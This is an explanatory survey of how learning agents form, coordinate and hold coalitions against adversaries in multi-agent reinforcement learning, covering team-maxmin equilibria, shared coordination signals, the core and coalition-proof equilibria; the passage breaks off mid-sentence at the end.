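# Coalitions of learning agents against adversaries: formation, defection and deception in multi-agent reinforcement learning

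## What does a coalition of learning agents need in order to succeed against an enemy?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn at the same time, by trial and error, to act in ways that raise their own reward or a shared one. Agents with a common opponent can often do better as a coalition, a group that acts together for mutual gain, than each could alone. Game theorists have studied coalitions since at least the 1940s. Experiments with learning agents are much more recent, and in some of them, agents trained by methods that work well against a single opponent failed to form alliances that would have benefited them.

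A three-player game shows the problem. Each player picks 0 or 1 without seeing the other picks. If all three match, nobody wins or loses. Otherwise, the two players in the majority get half a point each and the third loses a point. Ge, Wang and colleagues (2024) study this majority-vote game in *Securing Equal Share*. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had used it in an early work of game theory.

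Suppose that players A and B toss one coin that C cannot see, and both play what it shows. Half the time C matches them and everyone scores zero. Otherwise C is alone and loses a point. On average, C loses half a point a round and A and B gain a quarter each, whatever C plays. If A and B toss separate coins instead, all three players average zero.

### How several agents learn at once

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a single agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. It then adjusts its policy, which is its rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed. It tries to maximize the sum of its rewards over time, usually giving later rewards somewhat less weight.

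The usual model for several agents is the Markov game, or stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, list its five parts: the number of agents, the possible states, the actions open to each agent, a transition function, and a reward function for each agent. At every step, all the agents act simultaneously. The current state and their combined actions determine each agent's reward and the probability of each possible next state. In many versions, agents see only part of the state. The majority vote is a very simple case, with a single state and two actions per agent.

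How far the agents' interests agree depends on their rewards. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) distinguishes common-reward games, where every agent receives the same reward, zero-sum games, where the rewards always add up to zero, and general-sum games, which have no such restriction. The majority vote is zero-sum across its three players, yet A and B can both gain at C's expense.

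Learning agents also start with much less knowledge than players in game theory, who are usually assumed to know the rules and everyone's rewards. Albrecht and colleagues point out that an agent in multi-agent reinforcement learning typically knows neither the transition function nor any reward function, including its own, and observes only the rewards it receives. It therefore cannot work out from the rules whether a partner would gain by betraying it, and has to learn this from experience, which may harm it.

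The simplest approach is independent learning. Each agent updates its policy from its own feedback alone and treats the other agents as part of the environment. Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, note its practical appeal: it needs no central learner and no traffic of messages, both of which become expensive in large systems. The weakness is that this "environment" keeps changing. If one player of Rock-Paper-Scissors always plays Rock, the other should learn to play Paper. Once the first player has adapted to that, Paper is the wrong lesson. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts the effect into a formula. With only two agents, the odds that agent 1, taking action $a_1$ in state $s$, will find itself next in state $s'$ come to:

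$$P_1(s' \mid s, a_1) = \sum_{a_2} \pi_2(a_2 \mid o_2)\, P(s' \mid s, a_1, a_2)$$

The sum runs over all of agent 2's possible actions $a_2$ and weights each by the probability that agent 2 picks it under its policy $\pi_2$ after observing $o_2$. The rules of the game fix $P$, but $\pi_2$ changes whenever agent 2 learns. $P_1$ then changes too, so agent 1's earlier experience may mislead it. With more agents, the sum runs over all combinations of the others' actions.

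Self-play deals with part of this difficulty by training an agent against copies or past versions of itself. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) credits it with better-than-human play in Go, chess and poker. OpenAI used it to train OpenAI Five, which plays Dota 2, a video game between two teams. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the system played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. The older opponents were meant to keep it from forgetting how to beat styles of play that its newest version no longer used.

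### Safety against one opponent, and its loss against two

Learning might settle at what game theory calls a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one for each agent, in which every policy is a best response to the rest. A best response is the policy that earns an agent the most given what all the others do, so no agent in a Nash equilibrium gains by changing only its own policy. John Nash proved that every finite game has at least one such equilibrium if players may choose their actions at random with fixed probabilities.

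For two players in a zero-sum game there is a stronger result, the minimax theorem, which von Neumann published in 1928. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, make it the starting point of their work on alliances. With $M$ for the table of payoffs to the first player, and $x$ and $y$ for the odds with which the two players choose their actions, it reads:

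$$\max_x \min_y x^{\top} M y = \min_y \max_x x^{\top} M y = V$$

The left side is what the first player earns if it must announce its odds before the opponent replies. The middle is what it earns if the opponent announces first. Because the two are equal, announcing first is no disadvantage, and each player has a policy that guarantees its side of the value $V$ whatever the other does. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, that policy is to play each move a third of the time, and $V$ is zero. A player can follow it without knowing anything about the opponent. Self-play works so well in two-player games in large part because an agent that comes close to equilibrium is close to safe against every opponent.

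With three players the equality can fail, as it does in the majority vote. If C announces its odds first, its best choice is to play 0 and 1 equally often. A and B can then both play 0, and C loses half a point a round on average. If A and B announce first, each with separate odds, C can always find a reply worth at least zero. The two sides of the equation are therefore minus one half and zero. If A and B share a private coin, C gets minus one half in either order. The theorem then applies again, because the pair amounts to a single opponent, but the value it guarantees C is a loss.

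Playing an equilibrium policy does not protect C either. "Everyone plays 0" and "everyone plays 1" are both Nash equilibria of the majority vote, but a player who has settled on 0 loses a point every round if the other two have settled on 1. The definition of equilibrium covers one agent changing its policy alone, not two agents changing together.

Ge and colleagues tested how this affects self-play. They fixed two opponents who each played 0 in 49% of rounds and 1 in 51%, so the correct policy was always to play 1. Self-play from scratch, which doesn't take the actual opponents into account, ended at the wrong policy in 52 of 100 runs. A learner that trained against the actual opponents found the correct policy in all 100. The gains or losses were only about a hundredth of a point per round, but these opponents were not trying to win. Every learned policy, including the correct one, would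 have lost a full point per round against opponents free to choose the worst case for it.

Keeping the game zero-sum does not preserve any of the protection. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) observes that any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game once a dummy player is added who does nothing and absorbs the difference. Reaching an equilibrium is also hard. Yorulmaz and colleagues proved, given a conjecture about computational hardness, that independent learners in general Markov games cannot closely approximate even a coarse correlated equilibrium in polynomial time. That is a looser kind of equilibrium, in which no agent gains by rejecting a joint random plan before it knows its own part.

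### Members, adversaries and messages

A team is a coalition with fixed membership and a single reward shared by all members. Its members have no motive to defect, which means to leave the coalition or withhold their share of the effort for a higher reward. Most coalitions are looser. In the majority vote, A and B receive separate rewards, and either would do just as well allied with C.

An adversary is an agent or group whose gain is the coalition's loss. It can exploit the coalition by responding to behaviour it can predict. An agent's exploitability is usually measured by how much a best response earns against it. An adversary can also deceive, using a message or an action such as a feint to make another agent believe something false and so act to the adversary's benefit.

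Albrecht and colleagues model a message as an action that other agents can observe but that does not change the state of the environment. Game theorists call messages cheap talk when they bind nobody and sending them does not reduce the sender's payoff. Learning agents start without a common language, so a message such as "I will play 1" gets its meaning only from past rounds. A sender that has kept its word for a thousand rounds can profit by breaking it in the next, because the other agents have learned to believe it.

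The risk to a coalition depends on what it knows about the adversary. The easiest case is an open adversary with a fixed policy, because the members then need only a joint best response. Agents that learn separately may still fail to find that response or keep to it.

Unlike an outside enemy, an adversary hidden among the members hears the plan. If C could see the coin that A and B toss, C would match it every time and A and B's gain would fall to zero. In hidden-role games such as Mafia and Avalon, a few traitors know one another, while the honest majority do not know who the traitors are. Engineers face a related problem with a Byzantine agent, a team member that may act arbitrarily badly because it is faulty or an adversary controls it.

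An adversary, whether open or hidden, may also be learning. If A and B always play 1, a learning C will soon play 1 too, and the alliance will earn nothing. The fair coin protects them because it gives C no pattern to learn. A coalition that acts as one player against one opponent in a zero-sum game thus regains the guarantee of the minimax theorem. A lone learner facing several opponents has no such guarantee. Ge and colleagues proved that in some games no learner can secure even an equal share if its opponents adapt fast enough, even when those opponents all use the same policy. When the opponents adapt slowly, an algorithm that tracks them can come close to an equal share over many rounds.

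### Coordination, loyalty and trust

A coalition can succeed against an enemy only if its members coordinate, have reason to stay loyal, and know whom to trust. Hughes and colleagues reach a similar list by studying many-player games: teams that form during play have to coordinate internally, their members have to contribute to a good that is only partly their own, and agents have to decide which teams to join. Where the enemy can lie or hide, that last decision depends largely on whom to believe.

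Willing and honest partners can still fail to coordinate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes two drones providing network coverage that both fly to the same busy spot, congesting it and leaving another area uncovered. An adversary looking for a gap would find one there. Sharing one reward does not solve this by itself. In an example from Maisonhaute and colleagues, two agents collect resources for a common score. One walks away from a resource just as the other picks one up, so the score rises and the first agent learns that walking away was a good move.

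Partners can lack loyalty even when the best plan is obvious and each knows who the other is. The classic case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two prisoners are questioned separately. In Zhang and colleagues' version, each serves two years if both lie and seven if both confess. If only one confesses, that prisoner serves one year and the other serves eight. Their best joint plan against the interrogator is to lie. Yet confessing shortens a prisoner's own sentence by one year whatever the partner does, so two prisoners who each follow their own interest serve seven years instead of two. Hughes and colleagues call the situation an alliance dilemma when two players who could ally against the rest face this kind of temptation to betray each other or fear of being betrayed.

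A coalition can fail because of misplaced trust. Imagine three patrol robots that share one reward for stopping an intruder. They have learned an efficient routine in which one scouts and the other two immediately go to whichever gate it reports. If the intruder takes control of the scout and makes it report the wrong gate, the other two will go there together and miss the intruder, even though both are loyal and coordinate perfectly.

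## How well can a loyal team do against a known enemy?

The easiest coalition to analyse is a team whose members share one reward and can all identify the enemy. No member gains by leaving or has to work out who is lying, but the members still have to coordinate.

Some teams can agree on tactics beforehand but cannot communicate during play, except through actions that everyone sees. Farina, Celli and colleagues, in *Ex ante coordination and collusion in zero-sum multi-player extensive-form games*, give the examples of two bridge defenders playing against a declarer, poker players secretly colluding against a third player, and bidders rigging an auction. How much such a team can guarantee itself depends heavily on whether its members can coordinate their random choices.

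### The value of a secret coin

In 1997 Bernhard von Stengel and Daphne Koller defined the best result that a team can guarantee without shared randomness. Each of the $n$ members picks its own policy $x_i$ and makes its random choices separately. The enemy then picks the policy $y$ that hurts the team most:

$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_n}\ \min_{y}\ u_T(x_1,\dots,x_n,y)$$

Here $u_T$ is the team's expected reward. Together with a suitable reply from the enemy, the policies that solve the problem form a team-maxmin equilibrium. Against a single enemy, this equilibrium is the best Nash equilibrium for the team, according to *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023), and its value is unique.

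Celli and Gatti added a coordination device for games with many moves in *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (2017). Just before play, the device draws a joint plan at random and gives each member its part. The enemy may know the odds but not the draw. For a team of two, with $P_1$ and $P_2$ for the sets of complete plans open to the members and $\mu$ for the odds of each pair of plans, the team solves:

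$$\max_{\mu \in \Delta(P_1 \times P_2)}\ \min_{y}\ \sum_{p_1,\,p_2} \mu(p_1,p_2)\, u_T(p_1,p_2,y)$$

$\Delta$ is the set of all probability distributions over the pairs. The solution is a team-maxmin equilibrium with a coordination device, or TMECor. The device sends no signals once play begins. Celli and Gatti treat a device that keeps sending recommendations during the game as a separate and more powerful tool.

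*Multi-Agent Coordination in Adversarial Environments through Signal Mediated Strategies* (Cacciamani, Celli and colleagues, 2021) shows how much the device helps with a small game in which two team members and an enemy each choose left or right without seeing the other choices. The team earns $K$ if both members match the enemy and nothing otherwise.

Suppose the members randomize separately, one playing left with probability $p$ and the other with probability $q$. The team then averages $pqK$ if the enemy plays left and $(1-p)(1-q)K$ if it plays right, and the enemy will choose the side with the lower average. The product of these averages is $p(1-p)\,q(1-q)K^2$. Since $p(1-p)$ and $q(1-q)$ are each at most $1/4$, the product is at most $K^2/16$, so the lower average is at most $K/4$. The members reach $K/4$ by each playing left half the time.

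If the two teammates toss one coin that the enemy can't see, and both play left on heads and right on tails, they match the enemy half the time whatever it does and average $K/2$. No other plan guarantees more, because the chances of "both left" and "both right" add up to at most one, so one of them is at most a half.

If the enemy sees the coin, it plays the opposite side every time and the team earns nothing, which is worse than the $K/4$ available without coordination. The shared coin still beats separate ones if the enemy sees fewer than half of the tosses.

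As in the majority vote, the secret coin restores the minimax theorem. Members who randomize separately can secure only $K/4$ if they commit to their odds first. If the enemy commits first, they can secure at least $K/2$ by both playing the side it is more likely to play. With the coin, they can secure $K/2$ whoever commits first.

A fair coin is not always the best device. Suppose matching on the left gives the team $K$ and matching on the right gives only $K/2$. The enemy will favour the right, so the device should choose right two times in three, which guarantees $K/3$. If members randomize separately, each should play left with probability $\sqrt{2}-1$, or about 41%, which guarantees only about $0.17K$. *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (2016) points out that such irrational probabilities can arise with just two teammates and three different payoffs. A computer can then give the exact solution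 only as a formula, not as fractions.

Teammates who share a secret coin flip can also use it to hide a message from the enemy. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one team member sees a random bit and publicly announces a bit. The partner and the enemy then each guess the original bit, and the team wins only if the partner is right and the enemy is wrong. An honest announcement would help the enemy as much as the partner. Instead, the first member can tell the truth on heads and lie on tails. The partner can then decode the announcement perfectly, while the enemy learns nothing from it and guesses right half the time.

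Cacciamani and colleagues also built a patrolling game in which the enemy attacks one of four sites and two guards must both be there. The table compares the four games. The last column assumes the team keeps following its secret-coin plan after the enemy learns to read the device.

| Game | Separate randomness | Secret device | Device exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match left or right, both worth $K$ | $K/4$ | $K/2$ | 0 |
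| Match left for $K$ or right for $K/2$ | about $0.17K$ | $K/3$ | 0 |
| Pass on a secret bit (win 1, lose −1) | −1/2 | 0 | −1 |
| Guard four sites (win 1, lose −1) | −7/8 | −1/2 | −1 |

The gap can be much wider in longer games. Farina and colleagues note that coordination can multiply a team's reward by a factor proportional to the number of ways the game can end.

### A team as one player who forgets

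A team with a shared reward resembles a single player who decides for every member but has a poor memory, which game theorists call imperfect recall. In bridge, this player would look at one defender's cards, choose a card to play, and forget that hand before looking at the other defender's. In the left-or-right game, it chooses for the first member and forgets that choice before choosing for the second.

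A player can randomize by drawing a complete plan before the game and sticking to it, or by making a fresh random choice at each decision. The two methods are equally powerful for a player who remembers everything (Kuhn's theorem), but a forgetful player can do better with the first. The team earns $K/2$ if it draws "both left" or "both right" in advance, but $K/4$ if it tosses a new coin for each member, because the members then disagree half the time.

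Most multi-agent reinforcement learning uses the second method, in which each agent draws its actions separately from its own policy. Two such policies can produce "left, left" half the time and "right, right" half the time only if both agents observe the same signal and use it to choose. Without that signal, more training does not help, because no pair of separate policies can represent the best plan.

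Team members who can see each other's earlier moves can use them as signals, although the enemy may see them too. If the game provides no shared observation, the team needs its own signal. Farina and colleagues proved that any coordinated plan is equivalent to randomly choosing a set of separate policies, one for each member, so a signal drawn before play is enough. Each member then needs one policy for every value of the signal.

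### Why the best plan is hard to find

If each player moves only once and the payoff table is known, the device makes the team's problem easy. The team becomes one player whose moves are combinations of the members' actions, and linear programming, a standard optimization method, solves the resulting two-player game. Without the device, the problem is much harder. *Team-maxmin equilibrium* reports that finding a team-maxmin equilibrium is FNP-hard, and that no efficient method can approximate its value to within a small fixed error in every game. FNP-hardness is the counterpart of NP-hardness for problems that ask for a solution rather than a yes-or-no answer. No known algorithm solves all problems of either kind in polynomial time, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

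When players move several times, the best plan is hard to find even with the device. A complete plan specifies an action for every situation a member might face. A member with ten possible situations and two actions in each has 1,024 plans, so two such members have more than a million pairs.

Farina and colleagues note that even computing the team's best response to an enemy with a fixed, known policy is NP-hard and hard to approximate. A single player who forgets nothing can solve that problem by working backwards from the end of the game. On a team, each defender's best card depends on what the other would do with each hand it might hold, so their plans have to be worked out together.

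Private information makes a TMECor hard to compute. Cacciamani and colleagues proved that computing one takes only polynomial time if the members' only private information is their own moves, as in the left-or-right game. Members who have agreed on a plan can work out each other's moves from it, so the team does no worse if it forgets those moves.

The method of Carminati and colleagues extends this idea. They imagine a coordinator who sits at the poker table, sees the public betting but not the cards, and gives each member an instruction for every card it might hold. When a member bets, the coordinator rules out the cards for which it had prescribed something else. The members can simulate this coordinator in their heads, so they need no messages. In a game with $|H|$ positions and at most $b$ actions at each decision, the method needs a structure of size

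$$O\!\left(|H|\,(b+1)^{k+1}\right)$$

where $k$ measures how much the members' private information differs. The structure is manageable when they know nearly the same things and grows exponentially as their knowledge diverges. In the tests of Carminati and colleagues, the method found equilibria much faster than the best earlier ones when $k$ was small. They also proved that, under a standard assumption about computation, no method can avoid a cost of roughly this kind.

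### Fictitious team-play

Farina and colleagues took a different approach in 2018, starting from fictitious play, a procedure from the 1950s for two-player games. Each side repeatedly finds its best response to the average of the other side's past play. In a two-player zero-sum game, these averages converge to an equilibrium.

To apply this to a team of two, they added an imaginary opening move in which the team secretly picks a complete plan for the first member. The second member knows the plan and the enemy does not. The team now forgets nothing that matters, and the theory of two-player games applies. Their algorithm, fictitious team-play, starts with an enemy that chooses at random and repeats four steps:

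1. Find the team's best response to the enemy's average play. It consists of one fixed plan for the first member and a matching policy for the second.
2. Add this response to the team's average. In round $t$ it gets a weight of $1/t$, so all rounds count equally.
3. Find the enemy's best response to the team's new average.
4. Add that response to the enemy's average in the same way.

In the left-or-right game, the team might begin with "both left". The enemy's best response is right, so in the second round the team replies with "both right". The team's average is now half of each, which is the best plan. Later rounds push the average off balance again, but by less and less. The final average serves as the coordination device, listing plans for the first member, the odds of drawing each, and a matching policy for the second member.

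The first step contains the NP-hard problem. The algorithm passes it to commercial optimization software and, after 15 seconds, uses the best answer found. Stopping at any time therefore yields a usable plan, but not necessarily an exact solution.

Farina and colleagues tested fictitious team-play on simplified three-player poker, with two players colluding against the third. On the largest version of Kuhn poker, with seven card ranks, it came within 0.5% of equilibrium, measured against the range of possible payoffs, in about 24 minutes. The previous best method took 2 hours and 50 minutes, though it was faster on some of the smallest versions. The older method ran out of memory on Leduc poker, a larger game. Fictitious team-play came within 1% there in about an hour and a half with three ranks and just under seven hours with four, but did not reach 0.5% within a day in either case.

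Even with an ideal coordination device, the colluding pair could not always overcome a disadvantage in the rules. It broke even or came out ahead in all 14 cases where the opponent sat first or second, but lost money on average in five of the seven games where the opponent sat third.

### Learning what a signal means

Fictitious team-play needs a complete description of the game, which learning agents usually lack. In *Coordination in Adversarial Sequential Team Games via Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Celli, Bongo and colleagues introduced Soft Team Actor-Critic, which learns a coordinated plan from experience. At the start of each game, it draws a random signal from a small set and shows it to both team members. The signals have no meaning at first, so the members have to learn by trial and error to attach the same behaviour to the same signal.

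The method builds on actor-critic learning, in which one neural network, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow. During training, the critic receives the private information of both members. Each actor receives only its own information and the signal, so the members can play without the critic afterwards. The actors also get a small bonus for acting unpredictably, which keeps them from settling on a poor strategy too early. The members share the parts of the network that interpret the signal, which Celli and colleagues found essential for a signal to mean the same thing to both.

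They tested the method on the left-or-right game with $K = 100$, scoring each team by what it earned against an enemy playing a best response. A learning version of fictitious play, whose agents shared their rewards but had no signal, stayed near 25, the most a team can guarantee when its members randomize independently. An actor-critic team without signals kept switching between "both left" and "both right". Its members chose the same side, but the enemy could exploit them once it noticed which one. With two signals, the team came close to the optimum of 50.

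When one side was worth 100 and the other 50, two equally likely signals were not enough to produce the ideal split. With three, the members learned that split, playing for the smaller prize on two signals and the larger on one. In Leduc poker, where players see each other's bets, teams often coordinated reasonably well without signals, though signals helped.

Cacciamani and colleagues went further with signal-mediated strategies, in which the team learns the odds of the signals as well as their meaning. Training has two phases. In the first, the team members can see each other's moves, and the system records games in which they coordinate well. It then deletes from the records whatever a member would not see in a real game. In the second phase, the members learn to imitate the recorded play with the help of a signal. For an observation $o$ and signals numbered $k$, the odds of a pair of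 actions are:

$$\Pr(a_1,a_2 \mid o) = \sum_k \mu(k)\,\pi_1(a_1 \mid o,k)\,\pi_2(a_2 \mid o,k)$$

Here $\mu(k)$ is the learned probability of signal $k$, and $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the members' policies. With only one signal, the formula reduces to two separate policies and cannot produce the "both left or both right" plan.

The method came close to the best possible reward on the left-or-right game with unequal prizes and on a longer version in which each team member moves twice, but three established algorithms did not. One of them, SIC-MADDPG, also gave its agents a shared signal, so a signal does not guarantee that agents will learn to use it well. The results also depended on the quality of the recorded games, and were unstable when Cacciamani and colleagues collected the games with QMIX, which is not guaranteed to find an equilibrium in such games. In the patrolling game, the two guards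 learned to agree on which site each of four signals stood for, and they reached the optimal reward.

In these experiments, agents invented a shared code, but the games were tiny and the enemy never saw the signal. For larger games, *Team-PSRO for Learning Approximate TMECor in Large Team Games* (McAleer, Farina and colleagues) uses cooperative reinforcement learning to approximate coordinated plans for two opposing teams.

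### Guarantees without a shared signal

Teams that cannot share a secret signal, or can do so only with great difficulty, can still provably learn something useful. *Efficiently Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2022) studies Markov games in which a team with one shared reward faces a single adversary. In each round of its algorithm, IPGMax, every team member adjusts its own policy slightly to improve the team's reward, and the adversary then plays a best response. After many rounds, a linear program computes a final policy for the adversary.

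IPGMax provably comes within any chosen error $\varepsilon$ of a Nash equilibrium in polynomial time. The time depends on the sum of the team members' action counts, not their product. For ten members with five actions each, the sum is 50 and the product is almost ten million. The policies that IPGMax finds are also stationary, which means they depend on the current state but not on how long the game has lasted. In general Markov games, even a looser kind of equilibrium is intractable to compute if the policies must be stationary.

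A serious weakness of the guarantee is that the equilibrium may be bad for the team. In the left-or-right game, suppose both members always play left and the enemy always plays right, so the team earns nothing. A member who switches to right alone still earns nothing, because its partner is on the left, and the enemy has no reason to change. This is a Nash equilibrium, although the members would earn $K$ by switching together. Kalogiannis and colleagues do not guarantee the best equilibrium, because finding the team-maxmin equilibrium is intractable even with three players.

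A polynomial-time algorithm can also take very long to run. For a game with ten states, three players with two actions each, a discount factor of 0.9 and an error of 0.1, IPGMax's formula for the number of rounds gives more than $10^{29}$. The proof shows that the problem is tractable in principle, but practical methods would have to be far faster than its bound.

IPGMax also requires the rules of the game to be known. *Learning Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Yan and Panageas, 2024) removes this requirement with an algorithm in which agents observe only the state and their own rewards. The number of samples they need is again polynomial. The agents need almost no communication, but the team and the adversary must take turns updating their policies, which a real adversary might not do.

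*The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (2025) shows the limits of such guarantees. Finding a Nash equilibrium is complete for CLS, a class of hard problems, even with two team members and one adversary. An approximate equilibrium can still be found, but researchers do not expect an algorithm whose running time grows only with the number of correct digits.

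A second enemy makes a Nash equilibrium much harder to compute. In *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games*, Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026) proved that with two players on each side, finding even a moderately accurate equilibrium is PPAD-complete. The problem is therefore as hard as in games with no team structure, and computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for it. The result helps explain why natural learning methods failed to converge in earlier studies of two-against-two games. Whether finding a rough approximation, with a fixed error, is also hard remains open.

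These results concern players who randomize separately. If the members of each side in a one-move, two-against-two game can instead coordinate their random choices through a secret signal, the game again has only two players in effect, and linear programming solves it. A secret signal can therefore make a good plan easier to find as well as more rewarding.

All of this assumes that the members will follow the plan. Game theorists usually require that each player have a reason to obey the recommendation they receive. Farina and colleagues drop this requirement because team members can share the gains from coordination. A colluding poker player will fold a good hand to help a partner if the two split the winnings, but may refuse if each keeps their own chips. *Co-opetition Equilibrium in Adversarial Team Games with Heterogeneous Utilities* (2025) studies teams whose members value outcomes differently.

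## When does a member or a subgroup gain by leaving the coalition?

Once a team with one shared reward has found the best plan, no member can gain by abandoning it, but when members keep their own rewards, one of them, or several together, may earn more by leaving.

The simplest test of whether a coalition can survive this is the core. Suppose that each group $S$ of players could secure a total reward of $v(S)$ by itself, and that all the players together, the set $N$, earn $v(N)$. A division that gives $x_i$ to each player $i$ is in the core if it hands out exactly what there is and gives no group less than it could secure alone:

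$$\sum_{i\in N} x_i = v(N), \qquad \sum_{i\in S} x_i \ge v(S)\ \text{ for every group } S$$

If a group received less than $v(S)$, its members could leave and share the difference.

The core can be empty. Suppose any two of three players can take a prize of 1, and all three together can take only the same prize. For a division to be in the core, each pair must get at least 1 between them. Adding the conditions for the three pairs counts each player twice, so the three players must get at least 1.5 in total. The prize is only 1, so no division is in the core.

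The player left out of any two-player alliance can therefore break it with a better offer. If A and B agree to take half each, C can offer B 0.6 and keep 0.4. A now has nothing and can offer C an even split, which C prefers to 0.4. The offers can continue indefinitely, because at least one of any two allies gets at most half, and the outsider can offer that ally slightly more.

The core of the majority vote is also empty. Any pair can secure half a point a round, so a division in the core would have to total at least three quarters of a point, but the three payoffs always add up to zero. The core is empty in every zero-sum game where players can gain by forming coalitions. A larger joint prize can make the core non-empty. If all three players together could win 1.5, an even split would give each pair exactly the 1 it could take alone.

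The core applies only if players can divide the reward freely, the division binds them, and they know what each group could earn. The usual definition also gives each group one fixed value regardless of what outsiders do, which is a problem when outsiders can retaliate or an enemy can change its target.

### Departures that hold together

*Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information* (Aumann, 1960) defines a strong equilibrium for players who choose policies instead of dividing a prize. It is a set of policies from which no group can raise the payoff of all its members by switching together while everyone else keeps their policies. A single player counts as a group, so every strong equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium.

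Requiring that no group could gain by leaving is a very demanding test, because the departing group may itself fall apart. *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I* (Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston, 1987) considers players who can talk freely before the game but cannot make binding commitments. Any agreement between them has to be self-enforcing, and so does any plan to break it.

*Coalition-Proof Equilibrium* (Moreno and Wooders, 1996) defines an agreement as coalition-proof if no group has a self-enforcing departure that makes every member better off. A departure by one player is always self-enforcing. A departure by a larger group is self-enforcing only if no smaller group within it has a further self-enforcing departure that benefits all its own members.

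Suppose three defenders each decide whether to pay 1 towards a common defence. The defence succeeds if at least two pay, and success is worth 3 to each defender, whether or not it paid.

| Who pays | Each payer earns | Each non-payer earns | Nash equilibrium | Strong and coalition-proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 0 | Yes | No |
| One | −1 | 0 | No | No |
| Two | 2 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| All three | 2 | – | No | No |

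"Nobody pays" is a Nash equilibrium because a defender who paid alone would lose 1 and save nothing. But if two defenders start paying together, each goes from 0 to 2. Neither would then want to stop, because the defence would fail and the one who stopped would return to 0. Their joint deviation is therefore self-enforcing, so "nobody pays" is neither a strong nor a coalition-proof equilibrium.

When exactly two defenders contribute, a contributor who stops lowers their own payoff from 2 to 0, and the non-contributor would drop from 3 to 2 by starting. No group can gain by changing its choices together either. The non-contributor already earns the maximum, so they have no reason to join, and the defence fails unless both of the others contribute. All three contributing is not an equilibrium, because any one of them can stop and earn 3 while the other two keep the defence going. If two defenders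 stop at once for this reason, the defence fails.

The defenders still have to settle which one of them does not contribute. If they all randomize separately, in one equilibrium each contributes with a probability of about 79%. The defence then fails about 12% of the time, and each defender's average payoff is 1.87. A shared random signal that picks two contributors would raise the average to 2.33, and each defender would have a reason to follow it.

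The two stricter tests give different results for the Prisoner's Dilemma. In its only Nash equilibrium, both prisoners confess. Both would gain if they switched together to lying, so the equilibrium is not strong. But once they had agreed to lie, each would gain by confessing. Moreno and Wooders point out that such an unworkable plan should not upset the original agreement, so "both confess" is coalition-proof. A coalition-proof agreement can therefore be bad for everyone in it.

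### What a shared coin does for loyalty

Under Bernheim and colleagues' definition, players can randomize only independently. Moreno and Wooders allow shared randomness and show why it matters using three-player matching pennies, which closely resembles the left-or-right game. Two allies each win a penny if all three players show the same face, and each lose a penny otherwise. Their opponent loses two pennies if the faces all match and wins two otherwise.

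Without a shared coin, this game has no coalition-proof agreement. If all three players toss separately, the allies each lose half a penny per round on average. They could break even by both switching to heads, but that is not an equilibrium because the opponent would then switch to tails. If the allies both follow one coin toss hidden from the opponent, they break even and nobody can gain by deviating. The opponent cannot tempt one ally away, since both allies lose whenever the opponent gains.

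The majority vote is less safe, because C can offer A a partnership that benefits them both. Suppose that A and B follow their secret coin and A tells C the result. A and C can then both play the opposite of B, and each earns half a point every round. Without the betrayal, A gains an average of a quarter point per round and C loses an average of half a point. Neither A nor C could earn more by switching again, so the betrayal is self-enforcing.

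Repeating the game can protect B. Aumann proved in 1959 that the payoffs of strong equilibria in an endlessly repeated game are exactly those he calls acceptable in a single round. A payoff is acceptable if, for every group, the players outside it can prevent its members from all doing better at once. After a leak, B can toss a coin of its own, and A then averages at most a quarter of a point, as before. The theorem applies only to long-run averages, which a one-time gain from betrayal does not change. An agent that discounts later rewards may still betray its partner for that gain.

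### When every outcome tempts someone to leave

Some games have no coalition-proof outcome even with shared randomness. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) adapts an example from Bernheim and colleagues in which three players divide five coins. Each player votes for a ranking of the three. If at least two choose the same ranking, the player ranked first gets three coins, the second two and the last none. If all three votes differ, nobody gets anything.

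In any equilibrium of this game, the average payoffs add up to at most five coins, so the player with the second-highest average gets at most 2.5 and the player with the lowest gets at most 5/3. These two can both gain by voting together for a ranking that gives the first three coins and the second two. The player with three coins has the maximum and cannot gain by changing votes. The player with two could do better only by copying the outsider's vote, but if that paid more than two coins on average, it would already have been a profitable move in the original equilibrium. Neither player therefore gains by breaking the agreement, so every equilibrium is vulnerable to a pair of players leaving it together.

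When no outcome is fully stable, one can still look for the one that gives groups the least reason to leave. For dividing a reward, the standard solution is the nucleolus, which David Schmeidler introduced in 1969. It uses the excess of each group, which is what the group could secure alone minus what it receives:

$$e(S,x) = v(S) - \sum_{i\in S} x_i$$

The nucleolus is the division that makes the largest excess as small as possible, then the second largest, and so on. It is unique, and it lies in the core whenever the core is not empty. It divides the prize of 1 equally, giving each player a third. Every pair then has an excess of a third, and any other division would give some pair a larger excess.

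Liu and colleagues apply a similar idea to the players' actions. Their minimum average-strong equilibrium is a coordinated plan $\pi$, a probability distribution over the players' joint actions $a$, that solves:

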